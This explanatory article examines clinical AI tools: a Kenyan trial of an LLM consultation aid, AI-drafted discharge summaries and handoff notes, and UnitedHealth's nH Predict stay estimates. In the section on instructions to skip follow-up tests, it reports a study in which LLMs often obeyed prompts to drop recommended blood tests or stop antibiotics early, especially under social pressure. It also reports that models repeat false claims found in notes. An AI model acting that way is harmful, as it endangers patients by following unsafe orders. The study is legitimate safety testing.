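| All clinics | 80 failures in 4,000 (2.0%) | 88 failures in 4,000 (2.2%) |

The tool lowers the failure rate by a fifth in both kinds of clinic, with an odds ratio of about 0.8 in each. The overall failure rate is still higher in the AI group, because more of its patients went to the high-risk clinics.

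Differences between officers can shift the result in a similar way. Raw totals count every patient equally, so one officer with many patients and many failures can dominate a group's total. The statistical model treats failures under the same officer as related and gives less weight to each additional failure.

The adjustment is sound in principle, and it was part of the main analysis. But the trial report does not give the number of failures at each clinic, so readers can't check how much of the reversal comes from the uneven split. The reported estimates also favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them, so the 14 results are not independent confirmation.

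Michigan Public describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. This description omits that more patients had a treatment failure in the AI group, and that the decrease appears only after adjustment.

### What the confidence interval allows

If 20 of every 1,000 patients have a treatment failure without the tool, an odds ratio of 0.77 means about 15 would have one with it. The confidence interval runs from about 11 to about 22, so the results are compatible with the tool preventing nearly half of treatment failures or causing a few more. The investigators designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which would be a very large effect for any change to a consultation.

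The trial provides even less evidence about rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were hospitalized. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.94. Reviewers did not attribute any of these events to the tool. The abstract describes the tool as safe, but the investigators warn in their discussion that the trial could not establish its safety for rare events. Bilal Mateen, the senior investigator, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

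### Responses to 1,000 red alerts

The six family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice and judged whether the officer's response to it was clinically justified. The table combines the counts in the paper's flow diagram. "Good" covers advice the physicians rated definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and "bad" covers advice rated somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate.

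| | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral advice | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Bad advice | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| **All advice** | **195** | **573** | **232** | **1,000** |
| Response judged justified | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |
| Response judged unjustified | 15 | 487 | 214 | 716 |

Officers rejected good advice 206 times and followed bad advice at least partly 25 times. Rejecting good advice was more common mainly because far more of the advice was good. Hospital doctors also dismiss most rule-based medication alerts, but many of those alerts are wrong, whereas the panel approved of 92% of the model's advice.

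Officers fully followed similar shares of the good advice (20%) and the bad (21%), but they rejected 40% of the bad advice compared with 22% of the good. They seem to have recognised some of the bad advice, although these rates are imprecise because there were only 42 pieces of it.

Officers also rejected 26% of the advice that the panel rated highest, compared with 18% of the advice it rated only mostly safe and appropriate. But they fully followed the highest-rated advice more often too (26% compared with 12%). Perhaps the best advice was often a single clear recommendation, which an officer either follows or rejects, while weaker advice mixed useful suggestions with others that officers had reason to skip.

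*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger sample of bad advice, drawn from 1,469 records from the earlier version. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations (58%) appeared in the final notes. In the trial, officers at least partly followed 60% of the bad advice. Clinicians using the earlier version changed their notes in only 38% of encounters overall, so they were not simply accepting every recommendation. Some of the harmful advice in the final notes may have matched what they had already written.

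Such ratings depend heavily on the reviewers. Penda's own quality team had checked 100 cases from the earlier version and found no unsafe advice. At the rate Agweyu and colleagues found, the team should have found it in about eight.

### Why reviewers called most responses unjustified

The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. In 487 of those, the officer had followed part of the advice rather than ignoring it. The advice was good in at least 446 of the 487, because officers partly followed good advice 532 times and the panel judged only 86 partial responses of any kind justified.

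The paper does not report which parts of the advice officers followed. Suppose a red alert asks an officer to repeat a temperature reading, order a malaria test and stop an antibiotic. An officer who only repeats the reading has partly followed the advice, and so has one who only orders the test and stops the antibiotic. But the second officer has made the two changes most likely to matter, while the first may have left the patient on an unnecessary drug.

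The panel's verdicts on the officers' responses also add less to its ratings of the advice than they appear to. Officers fully followed 180 pieces of good advice, and the panel judged 180 full responses justified. Officers rejected 17 pieces of bad advice, and the panel judged 18 rejections justified. The diagram does not link the ratings to the verdicts, so these may not be the same cases. But the close match suggests that the panel usually called a response justified when it matched the panel's own opinion of the advice. The panel rarely, if ever, found a good reason for an officer to reject advice it approved of.

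### What reviewers can know from the notes

An officer may have a good reason for not acting on an alert but not record it in the notes. The patient may refuse the test or be unable to pay for it, or the drug may be out of stock. Some officers at Penda used to write their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, when it was too late to act on an alert. One clinician told Korom and colleagues that the tool flagged injections in red even when the notes already showed that the patient was vomiting everything. A reviewer could have found the reason in the notes in that case, but may not have been able to in the others.

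The LLM and the panel also read the same notes. If an officer leaves out a finding that changes the diagnosis, they can agree on advice that is wrong for the patient. The 92% therefore measures how well the advice suited the patient described in the notes.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers saw each patient, wrote a care plan and could revise it after feedback from an LLM. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient; the health worker's plans were not used in treatment. Later, the physician compared the plans from before and after the feedback without being told which was which.

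The on-site physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and in about 63% of the revised ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Academic doctors also reviewed the records of 59 patients, chosen because the on-site physicians saw large harms or large changes in their plans. The academics found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower in the revised ones. For the same 59 patients, the on-site physicians found a reduction of only 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

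The academics had more training, and they could read the on-site physician's notes as well as the health worker's. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics expected the extra treatment recommended by the LLM to help these patients more than the on-site physicians did. They may have been right about the long-term risks, but the on-site physicians had met the patients and may have had better grounds to doubt that more aggressive treatment would work.

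Laboratory tests gave a measure independent of either group's opinion. After the LLM's feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests for patients who turned out not to need them, but more unnecessary tests for urinary infection and anaemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three. The LLM's recommendations were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's choice of tests and drugs as towards it. This result is much less favourable to the LLM than the Kenyan panel's 92%, but does not contradict it, because a different choice can still be safe.

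Missing information was only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the LLM the symptoms recorded by the physician, its feedback improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Its results also may not apply to Penda's clinical officers, because the health workers were seeing many patients who would normally go to a physician.

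### Better records without better outcomes

The Kenyan panel also rated 2,000 records from the trial. When clinicians had the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But treatment failures did not fall measurably, and there are several possible reasons why.

Most of the patients were not very ill. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, investigator Alastair Denniston points out that many conditions in primary care get better by themselves. When 98% of patients do well without the tool, even a good tool can prevent few failures. A benefit would therefore be hard to detect, but that difficulty is not evidence that the tool helped patients.

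Officers also followed much of the advice only partly. If 40% of visits produced a red alert, roughly the rate in the 2025 study, and officers fully followed a fifth of them, they would have changed the whole plan as advised in only about 8% of visits. The tool could still prevent more than 8% of treatment failures, because partial responses would also help and failures may be concentrated in the visits with red alerts. But better adherence might not have been enough. In the 2025 study, coaching halved the rate of unresolved red alerts, but the difference in how patients felt was still too small to distinguish from chance.

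Fourteen days is too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure or diabetes. A longer trial could find such a benefit only if officers with the tool diagnosed or treated more of these patients, and they did not. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% without the tool, and started treatment in 17% of those patients, compared with 24%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the confidence interval excludes an increase of more than about 8% in the odds of a new diagnosis.

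The comparison group may also have learned from the tool. All 16 clinics had used the earlier version in 2024, and the trial began four days after the 2025 study ended. Unless the trial kept the same groups, many officers in its comparison group had probably just spent weeks working with AI Consult. If they had learned from it, the trial would underestimate the tool's benefit.

The best-supported explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the decisions. Officers could copy its suggestions into the record, which would make a treatment plan look more complete without necessarily changing what the patient received. Where the investigators counted specific decisions, they found little change. Among feverish patients, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it, and incorrect use of malaria drugs was also similar, though both groups were small. Spending on antibiotics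 fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the LLM cost, but this may only be because officers chose cheaper antibiotics.

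## Discharge summaries and handoff notes drafted by AI

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary for whoever takes over the care. It usually covers the diagnoses, what happened during the stay, the medicines, the test results and the plan for follow-up. According to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a single clinician often has to compile the summary from admission notes, ward-round entries, operation notes and laboratory results. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* notes that these documents are often incomplete or late. A handoff note serves a similar purpose inside the hospital, for example when the emergency department passes a patient to a ward.

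An LLM can read the notes and draft either document for a doctor to edit and sign.

### How a draft becomes a recommendation

People act on AI-drafted summaries and notes, though these don't look like advice because they describe the past and trigger no alerts. A pharmacist dispenses the medicines listed in a discharge summary, and a family doctor orders the blood tests requested in it and looks out for the results marked as pending. Once a doctor has signed the draft, it is the hospital's own account, and its readers can't tell which sentences a model wrote. Unlike the doctor who signed it, they usually can't check it against the notes.

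Mr E, an invented patient, is 74 and takes spironolactone, a heart-failure drug that can raise blood potassium. He arrives in hospital weak and dehydrated, with dangerously high potassium. On the second day a doctor stops the drug and writes down why. But the admission note lists spironolactone among his regular medicines, and three later notes contain the copied line "continue home medicines".

On the sixth day, a model reads one note recording that the patient's spironolactone was stopped and four suggesting that he still takes it. Its draft lists his home medicines, including spironolactone, as continued throughout the stay and omits a plan to repeat the potassium test within a week. Models do pass on errors from their source text. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a 2026 study of nine LLMs, which could repeat false medical claims when these appeared in realistic hospital notes.

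The doctor on duty met Mr E that morning. She shortens a paragraph, corrects a date and signs the draft. The sentence about spironolactone looks normal to her because many patients with heart failure take the drug.

The pharmacist has an old prescription for spironolactone on file and a new summary that matches it. Her software warns that the drug can raise potassium when combined with ramipril, which Mr E takes for his heart. Doctors often prescribe the two together, and she has dismissed this warning many times, so she dispenses both.

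At home, Mr E takes his tablets. His family doctor sees no request for a blood test and doesn't order one. Ten days later an ambulance brings Mr E back to hospital with an irregular heartbeat.

The draft contained one false statement and left out the test that would probably have revealed it in time. As in the San Francisco overdose, each person assumed that someone before them had checked.

### Handoff notes from the emergency department

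Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, built a system for a New York hospital using 1,600 emergency visits that ended in admission. One model picked out the important sentences in the notes, and a second, a small version of Llama 2, turned them into a summary. Fixed rules copied in the laboratory results, vital signs and medicines. Current models are far more capable, so the system's scores are weak evidence of how well one built today would perform.

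Three senior emergency doctors compared the system's note with the physician's own note for 50 patients and scored each note from 1 to 5. On the safety scale, 1 meant a life-threatening risk and 5 meant no identified risk. The reviewers assumed that nobody would correct the system's note before use.

| Average score out of 5 | AI note | Physician's note |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 |
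| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Overall safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |

These averages are close, but the worst ratings differ more. Each kind of note received 150 ratings, three per patient. For overall safety, where 1 means life-threatening, AI notes received 11 ratings of 2 and physicians' notes received one. When reviewers scored each type of fault separately, AI notes received 13 ratings of 2 for missing information and 11 for faulty logic, while physicians' notes received none for either. Reviewers noted invented facts in only five ratings and judged the risk slight in each.

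Automatic scores favored the AI notes, although doctors considered them less safe than the physicians' notes. On one measure, the share of pairs of consecutive words that a note has in common with a reference text, the AI notes scored 0.32 and the physicians' notes 0.09. The reference texts were handoff notes that the team had rewritten, and the model was trained on notes rewritten in the same way. Physicians scored lower because they used shorthand and included things they knew that were not in the record.

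The three reviewers had helped to design the system and prepare its training data, and the team included a company, Abstractive Health. Any bias from this would probably have favoured the AI, so the physicians' lead is credible. But Hartman and colleagues point out that such written handoff notes are not standard in emergency medicine, where doctors often hand over by word of mouth. Without AI, many hospitals may therefore have no written handoff note.

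### What discharge summaries leave out

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams et al., 2025) describes a better-controlled comparison at UCSF. GPT-4 Turbo, an LLM from 2023, used the notes from 100 hospital stays to write the narrative part of each discharge summary. Twenty-two senior doctors judged these texts and the physicians' originals without knowing which was which. Fourteen worked in hospitals and searched for errors. The other eight worked in primary care or nursing facilities, which receive such summaries.

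The reviewers rated overall quality about the same (3.67 out of 5 for the AI and 3.77 for the physicians) and had no clear preference. They found the AI's texts more concise and less comprehensive. The AI's texts also contained more errors.

| Errors per summary | AI draft | Physician's text | Share an editor must remove for the draft to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 | 51% |
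| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 | 30% |
| Inventions | 0.23 | 0.31 | None |
| All | 2.91 | 1.82 | 37% |

The last column is a break-even point calculated from the other two. The physicians' texts were finished documents, while the AI's were unedited drafts. If doctors remove more than about 37% of the errors in an AI draft and add none, the signed summary will contain fewer errors than one they write themselves. To break even on omissions, they would have to find about half of them.

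The physicians may only appear to have invented slightly more facts. A physician can add a true fact that is missing from the notes, and a reviewer who has only the notes would have to count it as invented.

Reviewers also scored the potential harm of each error from 0 to 7. The AI's errors averaged 1.35 and the physicians' averaged 1.34. Eleven errors, six by the AI and five by physicians, scored 4 or more, which means a potential for permanent harm or worse. Ten of the eleven were omissions, whereas much of the public worry about LLMs concerns invented facts.

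Williams and colleagues chose fairly simple cases, with stays of three to six days and no transfers between specialties. A model has more chances to make mistakes when summarizing a five-week stay under four teams, though a tired doctor would probably do worse on such a stay too.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a larger comparison with a tool built into the hospital's record system, also found that the AI left things out. In April 2025, eight clinicians assessed 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch academic hospital without knowing who had written them. The AI's summaries scored lower on completeness, about the same on correctness and higher on conciseness, so the total scores were level. However, both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's, and nine of the AI's (3.1%) were ultimately rejected. Adding up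 the scores lets brevity compensate for a missing fact, even one that a family doctor needs.

### What doctors change before they sign

Hospitals rely on the signing doctor to correct the AI's draft. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), Small, Austrian and colleagues tested this step on 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Ten residents read each patient's record for ten minutes. They then had three minutes to improve each of two accounts of the stay, one drafted by AI and one written by the hospital's clinicians, without knowing which was which.

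Residents changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the clinicians'. Small and colleagues conclude that the AI drafts were of higher quality, but residents may also have changed less of them because they trusted fluent writing too much.

Senior doctors then compared the edited versions, again without knowing their origin. They rated the AI-based versions as more complete. But they judged that the clinician-based version had fewer false statements in 52 of 200 comparisons, and that the AI-based version had fewer in only 19. They saw no difference in the other 129. Most of the 52 differences were slight, and the senior doctors attributed many of the AI's false statements to awkward wording and events in the wrong order.

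Some errors in the AI drafts remained after editing, but the experiment can't show what share. Nobody counted the errors before the residents started editing or judged whether the remaining ones could hurt a patient. Three minutes may also be less than a careful doctor would take. The tool has since changed. It used to summarise notes and then summarise the summaries, which put events in the wrong order, and newer models can read much more text at once. The drafts now link each fact to the note it came from. These links would help a doctor who doubts a sentence, but they don't reveal omissions, such as a blood test left out of the draft.

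*For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from speech, similarly notes that an omission is hard to spot because the editor has to recognise what is absent. It also cites evidence that human review of notes produced by speech recognition reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors were probably easier to find, since a misheard word often makes its sentence nonsensical and the doctor remembers what they said.

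### Why the amount of editing is a poor measure of safety

The most detailed figures on editing in live use come from clinic visits, where software listens to the conversation and drafts the note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words in 960 notes and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across doctors. The vendor supplied this measure for only these 960 notes, about an eighth of the AI notes in the pilot.

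The share of words a doctor changes in an AI draft, whether 2% or 69%, doesn't reliably show how carefully they checked it or whether they missed an important error. Some edits make a note easier to use but don't involve checking its facts. In interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians described replacing informal words, cutting repetition and reshaping text to fit the record system. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians removed a median of 71% of the lay terms from the section on the patient's history.

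The share of an AI draft that a clinician edits does not measure safety on its own, and neither does the override rate for alerts. The AI drafts at NYU ran to roughly 2,000 characters. In Mr E's summary, correcting "continued" to "stopped" after the word spironolactone would change at most nine characters, or less than 0.5% of a draft of that length. His doctor could rewrite a third of the draft for style and still leave the error in.

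Discharge summaries can also be harder to check than clinic notes, because the doctor who signs one may have first met the patient that day, while the doctor who edits a clinic note was at the visit an hour earlier.

Researchers need both the AI draft and the signed version of each document to find out which errors remain after review. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) reports a lack of public datasets that pair them. To fill this gap, its team studied edits in 30,000 patient encounters from a commercial note-drafting product, then had an LLM make similar edits to AI-written discharge summaries. The resulting dataset may help train better models, but it can't show which errors doctors miss, because no doctor edited those summaries.

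### A pilot in live use

Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes ten weeks of live use of MedAgentBrief, which runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at a 24-bed unit in California from August to October 2025. Every night the tool wrote a summary of each patient's stay from the doctors' notes. The unit's 11 doctors received the drafts by email each morning and could ignore them. They used AI text in 219 of 384 discharges (57%).

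The doctors gave feedback on 100 drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and made-up information in two. They rated 88 of the unedited drafts as having no potential for harm, 11 as having some potential for mild harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm.

In that one case, the draft correctly stated that the patient had changed from intravenous antibiotics to tablets. It did not mention that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment, or that the tablets were meant to prevent an unrelated infection. Without those details, a family doctor might mistake the tablets for the end of the treatment and stop them after a few days. The doctor who rated the draft saw a risk, but independent reviewers did not, so even this rating is uncertain.

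The results are encouraging about the drafts but provide little evidence about the documents that left the hospital. The doctors rated the unedited drafts and could report only the errors they noticed. A doctor who missed a false statement would have rated the draft as harmless and signed it. Feedback also covered only about a quarter of the discharges, and the doctors had chosen to use 88 of the 100 drafts. Even in a random sample of 100, finding no severe harm would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

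The doctors believed the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary. In the computer logs, the median time fell from 10.7 minutes to 7.8, a saving of about three minutes at best, and this could be due to chance. The doctors' burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. The Stanford researchers suggest that checking a draft feels like less work than writing one. This benefits a tired doctor, but less effort could also mean less thought about what the draft should have contained.

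April Liang, one of the investigators, found the drafts most helpful for complex patients with long stays whom she had first met shortly before discharge. One draft included a patient's anaemia, which hadn't caused the admission but which the family doctor needed to know about. Doctors also have the least personal knowledge of patients they meet this late, so they are less able to recognise when a draft is wrong.

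Stanford switched the tool off in April 2026, before its electronic health record vendor introduced a similar one. The pilot's error rates do not apply to the new tool, which will need its own evaluation.

### Comparing the drug lists

Medication reconciliation is a separate safeguard that should have caught the problem with Mr E's spironolactone. It compares what a patient took before admission, what the hospital gave and what the patient should take after discharge. Someone has to explain every difference. A correct comparison for Mr E would look like this:

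| Drug | Before admission | On the last day in hospital | After discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramipril | Yes | Yes | Continue |
| Spironolactone | Yes | No | Stop, because of high potassium |
| Laxative | No | Yes | Stop, needed only in hospital |

Ordinary software can find differences between the lists, but it can't determine whether a drug was left out deliberately or by mistake. The reason is usually in a note. An LLM could find the sentence from the second day and show it next to spironolactone, which would save a pharmacist from searching for it. It could also miss the sentence and recommend restarting the drug. That would be worse than an error in the narrative because it would be presented as a correction.

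None of the evaluations above tested this step. Williams and colleagues compared only the narrative part of the summary, and Small and colleagues only the account of the hospital stay. In the New York emergency department, fixed rules produced the medicines section. The Stanford tool worked from doctors' notes, not from the record of drugs given. The Singapore study had pharmacists review prescriptions but did not measure whether they could reconcile lists across a discharge. Good scores for AI-written narratives therefore do not justify letting a model decide the medication list.

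Software might instead audit the finished summary. Dasula, Desikan and colleagues (2026), in *CareTransition-Audit*, had 11 LLMs check 50 discharge summaries against 46 questions about completeness. The models' average completeness scores for the same summaries ranged from 54.9% to 74.2%, so a hospital's score would depend heavily on which model it chose. The best models reached only moderate agreement with clinicians' answers (a kappa of about 0.5), and all of them struggled to recognise unclear documentation. Such an audit might have flagged that Mr E's summary contained no follow-up test. It would probably have passed his medicines, because the summary did state what he was taking.

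### Instructions to skip a follow-up test

A model can also leave out a test because someone told it to. Hospitals write standing instructions for their tools, such as how long a summary should be, and a badly worded one could affect every patient. In a study published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested how LLMs respond when an instruction conflicts with safety.

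UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices* gives an example in which a model was told to skip recommended follow-up blood tests to reduce workload. Sometimes the instruction also claimed that the matter was urgent or that a supervisor had ordered it. The model had to choose one of four actions, including obeying, keeping the tests and asking a clinician for help. Another harmful choice was to stop antibiotics early without good reason.

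*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 20 models chose a potentially harmful action 16.6% of the time without a safety reminder and 10.1% of the time with one. The reminder, a short text that encouraged the model to verify the request or refer it to someone, helped 19 of the 20 models. The researchers gave the models 501 variants of 50 invented scenarios, plus 100 cases adapted from real discharge summaries, and repeated each combination ten times, which produced more than 10 million answers.

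Social pressure seems to account for much of the original rate. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites what appears to be the same research and reports that harmful decisions rose from 9.6% to 16% when the prompt applied social pressure. If it is the same research, the reminder roughly cancelled the effect of the pressure and left the models' underlying error rate unchanged.

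The study tested only models, so it can't show whether a doctor would have noticed that a blood test was missing or whether any patient would have been harmed. There is also no reason to expect that a reminder would work as well on the doctor who signs. In the cockpit experiments, telling people to verify every directive did not reduce their errors.

Lowering a model's rate of harmful choices can also cause alert fatigue. A model that referred every request to a clinician would make no harmful choices, but clinicians would soon start to overlook its queries.

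Hospitals that test their own tools this way will have to repeat each test. In 80.4% of the sets of ten identical runs, the model gave the same category of answer every time. The other sets varied, and some contained both safe and harmful choices. Given the same notes and instruction, a tool may include the potassium test in one draft and omit it from another.

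## Predicted length of stay and the end of nursing-home care

Some patients leave hospital too weak to go home and spend a few weeks in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. In the United States, an insurer often decides how many days of this care it will pay for. naviHealth, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group, reviews these stays for UnitedHealth's plans and other insurers. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long each patient will stay.

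The insurer decides whether to keep paying for care, and the doctors and therapists at the facility may think that the patient should stay longer. The patient can stay, but someone else then has to pay. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article critical of insurers in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate is now the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit over nH Predict.

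### From the estimate to the end of payment

The patients in the lawsuit belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. UnitedHealth Group describes the tool, nH Predict, in a court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The tool estimates the patient's length of stay, how much function they will regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and their risk of returning to hospital. It also shows where similar patients went afterwards. The facility, naviHealth's staff, the patient and the family can all receive this information.

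The tool reportedly bases its estimates on the records of 6 million past patients (Thubron, *UnitedHealthcare accused of using AI that denies critical medical care coverage*). The plaintiffs allege that it ignores a patient's other diseases and any illness caught in the facility. The lawsuit may never establish which facts the tool uses, because the court has ruled that UnitedHealth does not have to hand over its data, rules or source code. Past records show how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay.

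Mrs F, an invented patient, enters a facility after breaking her hip, and nH Predict estimates a stay of 17 days. A naviHealth care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the estimate to help choose a date to review her case, perhaps day 14. On that day the coordinator collects the facility's notes and can approve more days but can't deny them. If it is unclear whether Mrs F still qualifies, the coordinator refers her case to a medical director, who is a physician.

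Medicare covers a patient's stay in a nursing home only if she needs skilled care every day and, in practice, can get it only there. If the medical director decides that she no longer meets these requirements, she receives a notice that coverage will end. She can then appeal, pay for the stay herself or leave.

UnitedHealth says that only medical directors deny coverage and that they don't rely on nH Predict to do so. Even if that is true, the estimate can affect coverage by influencing when reviews happen. Suppose each review wrongly ends coverage for 5% of the patients who still need care. With two reviews, about 10% of these patients wrongly lose coverage, and with five reviews, about 23% do. A schedule with more reviews would therefore end more stays too early, even if the physician judged every case without seeing the estimate.

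The coordinators also determine which cases a physician sees. About 1,500 of them review continuing stays, while naviHealth has about 122 medical directors for all its work. A coordinator who hesitates to approve a longer stay sends the case to a physician, and only a physician can deny the stay.

### The alleged 1% target

In 2023, Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news site STAT, published an investigation of how insurers use such predictions to cut off payment. They drew on internal sources, confidential company documents and court records, according to Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI*. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises their claim that internal documents showed managers had set a goal for clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that the target dated from 2023 and that employees who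 missed it risked discipline.

For a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for judgment. If it applied to a coordinator's average, some patients could stay longer, but only if others left sooner. A coordinator with 20 patients projected to stay 17 days each would have 340 projected days and an allowance of 3.4 days. An extra week for one patient would be about twice that allowance.

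CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* reports UnitedHealth's reply, from a naviHealth spokesperson, that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and doesn't determine coverage. That could be true even if coordinators had a 1% target, because coordinators don't issue denials. The target would affect whether they extended a stay or referred it.

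### The Senate investigation

The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare and two other insurers. Its majority staff's report, *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), mentions performance goals that tied reviewers to algorithmic recommendations, but cites STAT for them, so it doesn't independently confirm the target.

Its own evidence includes an nH Predict report on a patient who entered a nursing facility on 3 June 2019. The projected stay was 16.6 days, and the patient's attorney said that naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17. The timing suggests that the prediction influenced the denial, but one case isn't enough to tell how often this happened. UnitedHealth says naviHealth began reviewing care for its plans in July 2019, so the patient probably had a different insurer.

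The subcommittee also found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, while its rate for all types of care barely changed (7.3% and 7.6%). For skilled nursing facilities alone, the denial rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6%.

These figures cover requests made before admission, whereas the lawsuit mainly concerns stays that the insurer stopped paying for. But a 2022 naviHealth presentation describes coordinators using nH Predict to choose a patient's placement. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided on admissions. UnitedHealth said in a later filing that coordinators have not used the tool in any part of these reviews since May 2023, which suggests they had used it in some way before then.

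The rise may also have had other causes, since UnitedHealthcare was introducing several kinds of automation. One model sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those a person needed to review. In early tests, reviews were faster and denials increased. According to the company's minutes, the extra denials were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may be right, but it is the company's own account. Clinicians still made the denials, so a rule that only a person may deny care did not stop the software from changing how often they denied care.

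### The lawsuit as of autumn 2026

The plaintiffs sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny coverage. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived, and both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

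In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce more documents, including records of how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve and how the company oversaw it (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also produce records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on care after hospital. These records could show whether the alleged target existed and whether anyone was penalized for missing it. The judge did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

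The plaintiffs say that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the human review they were promised. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, 2026), they argued that UnitedHealth had waited too long to raise a "filed-rate" defence against this claim. That defence limits challenges to prices filed with a regulator. On 1 September the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for naming experts to 14 October, according to a docket entry of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026).

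The same entry invited the parties to propose new dates for other steps. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and scheduled the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. The court has not found that UnitedHealth broke its contracts or that the tool denied anyone care.

A verdict might not settle whether the tool's predictions were accurate. UnitedHealth could have broken its promise of human review even if they were, and its reviewers could have followed inaccurate predictions without breaking that promise.

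### When overriding the estimate costs the employee

The clinicians in the earlier cases followed wrong advice because they trusted it, lacked time or failed to notice the error. If STAT's account is right, a naviHealth coordinator could recognise that an estimate was wrong and still have a reason to follow it.

Suppose Mrs F's coordinator thinks she needs 24 days. If the coordinator approves the extra week, the coordinator's own figures will show a stay seven days over the estimate. If the coordinator refers the case and coverage ends on day 17, the figures will match the estimate exactly. If day 17 turns out to be too early, the insurer may find out only if Mrs F appeals. The coordinator can override the estimate, but every override counts against the coordinator, even when it is correct, and failing to override seldom does.

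Workload can have the same effect without any target. Approving more days means another review a few days later, while a stay that ends on schedule needs no more work. An employer that counts completed cases would therefore discourage overrides even if no manager mentioned the algorithm.

This pressure makes a low override rate even harder to interpret. Coordinators may rarely depart from the estimate because it is accurate or because they are afraid to. Comparing actual stays with the projections could help distinguish these explanations. Patients recover at different speeds, so if medical need alone determined when they left, many would leave well before or after the projected day. If stays clustered tightly around the projection, and more so after managers introduced a target, the target would be a likely cause. Some clustering could be harmless, because families and facilities also use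 the estimate to arrange the journey home.

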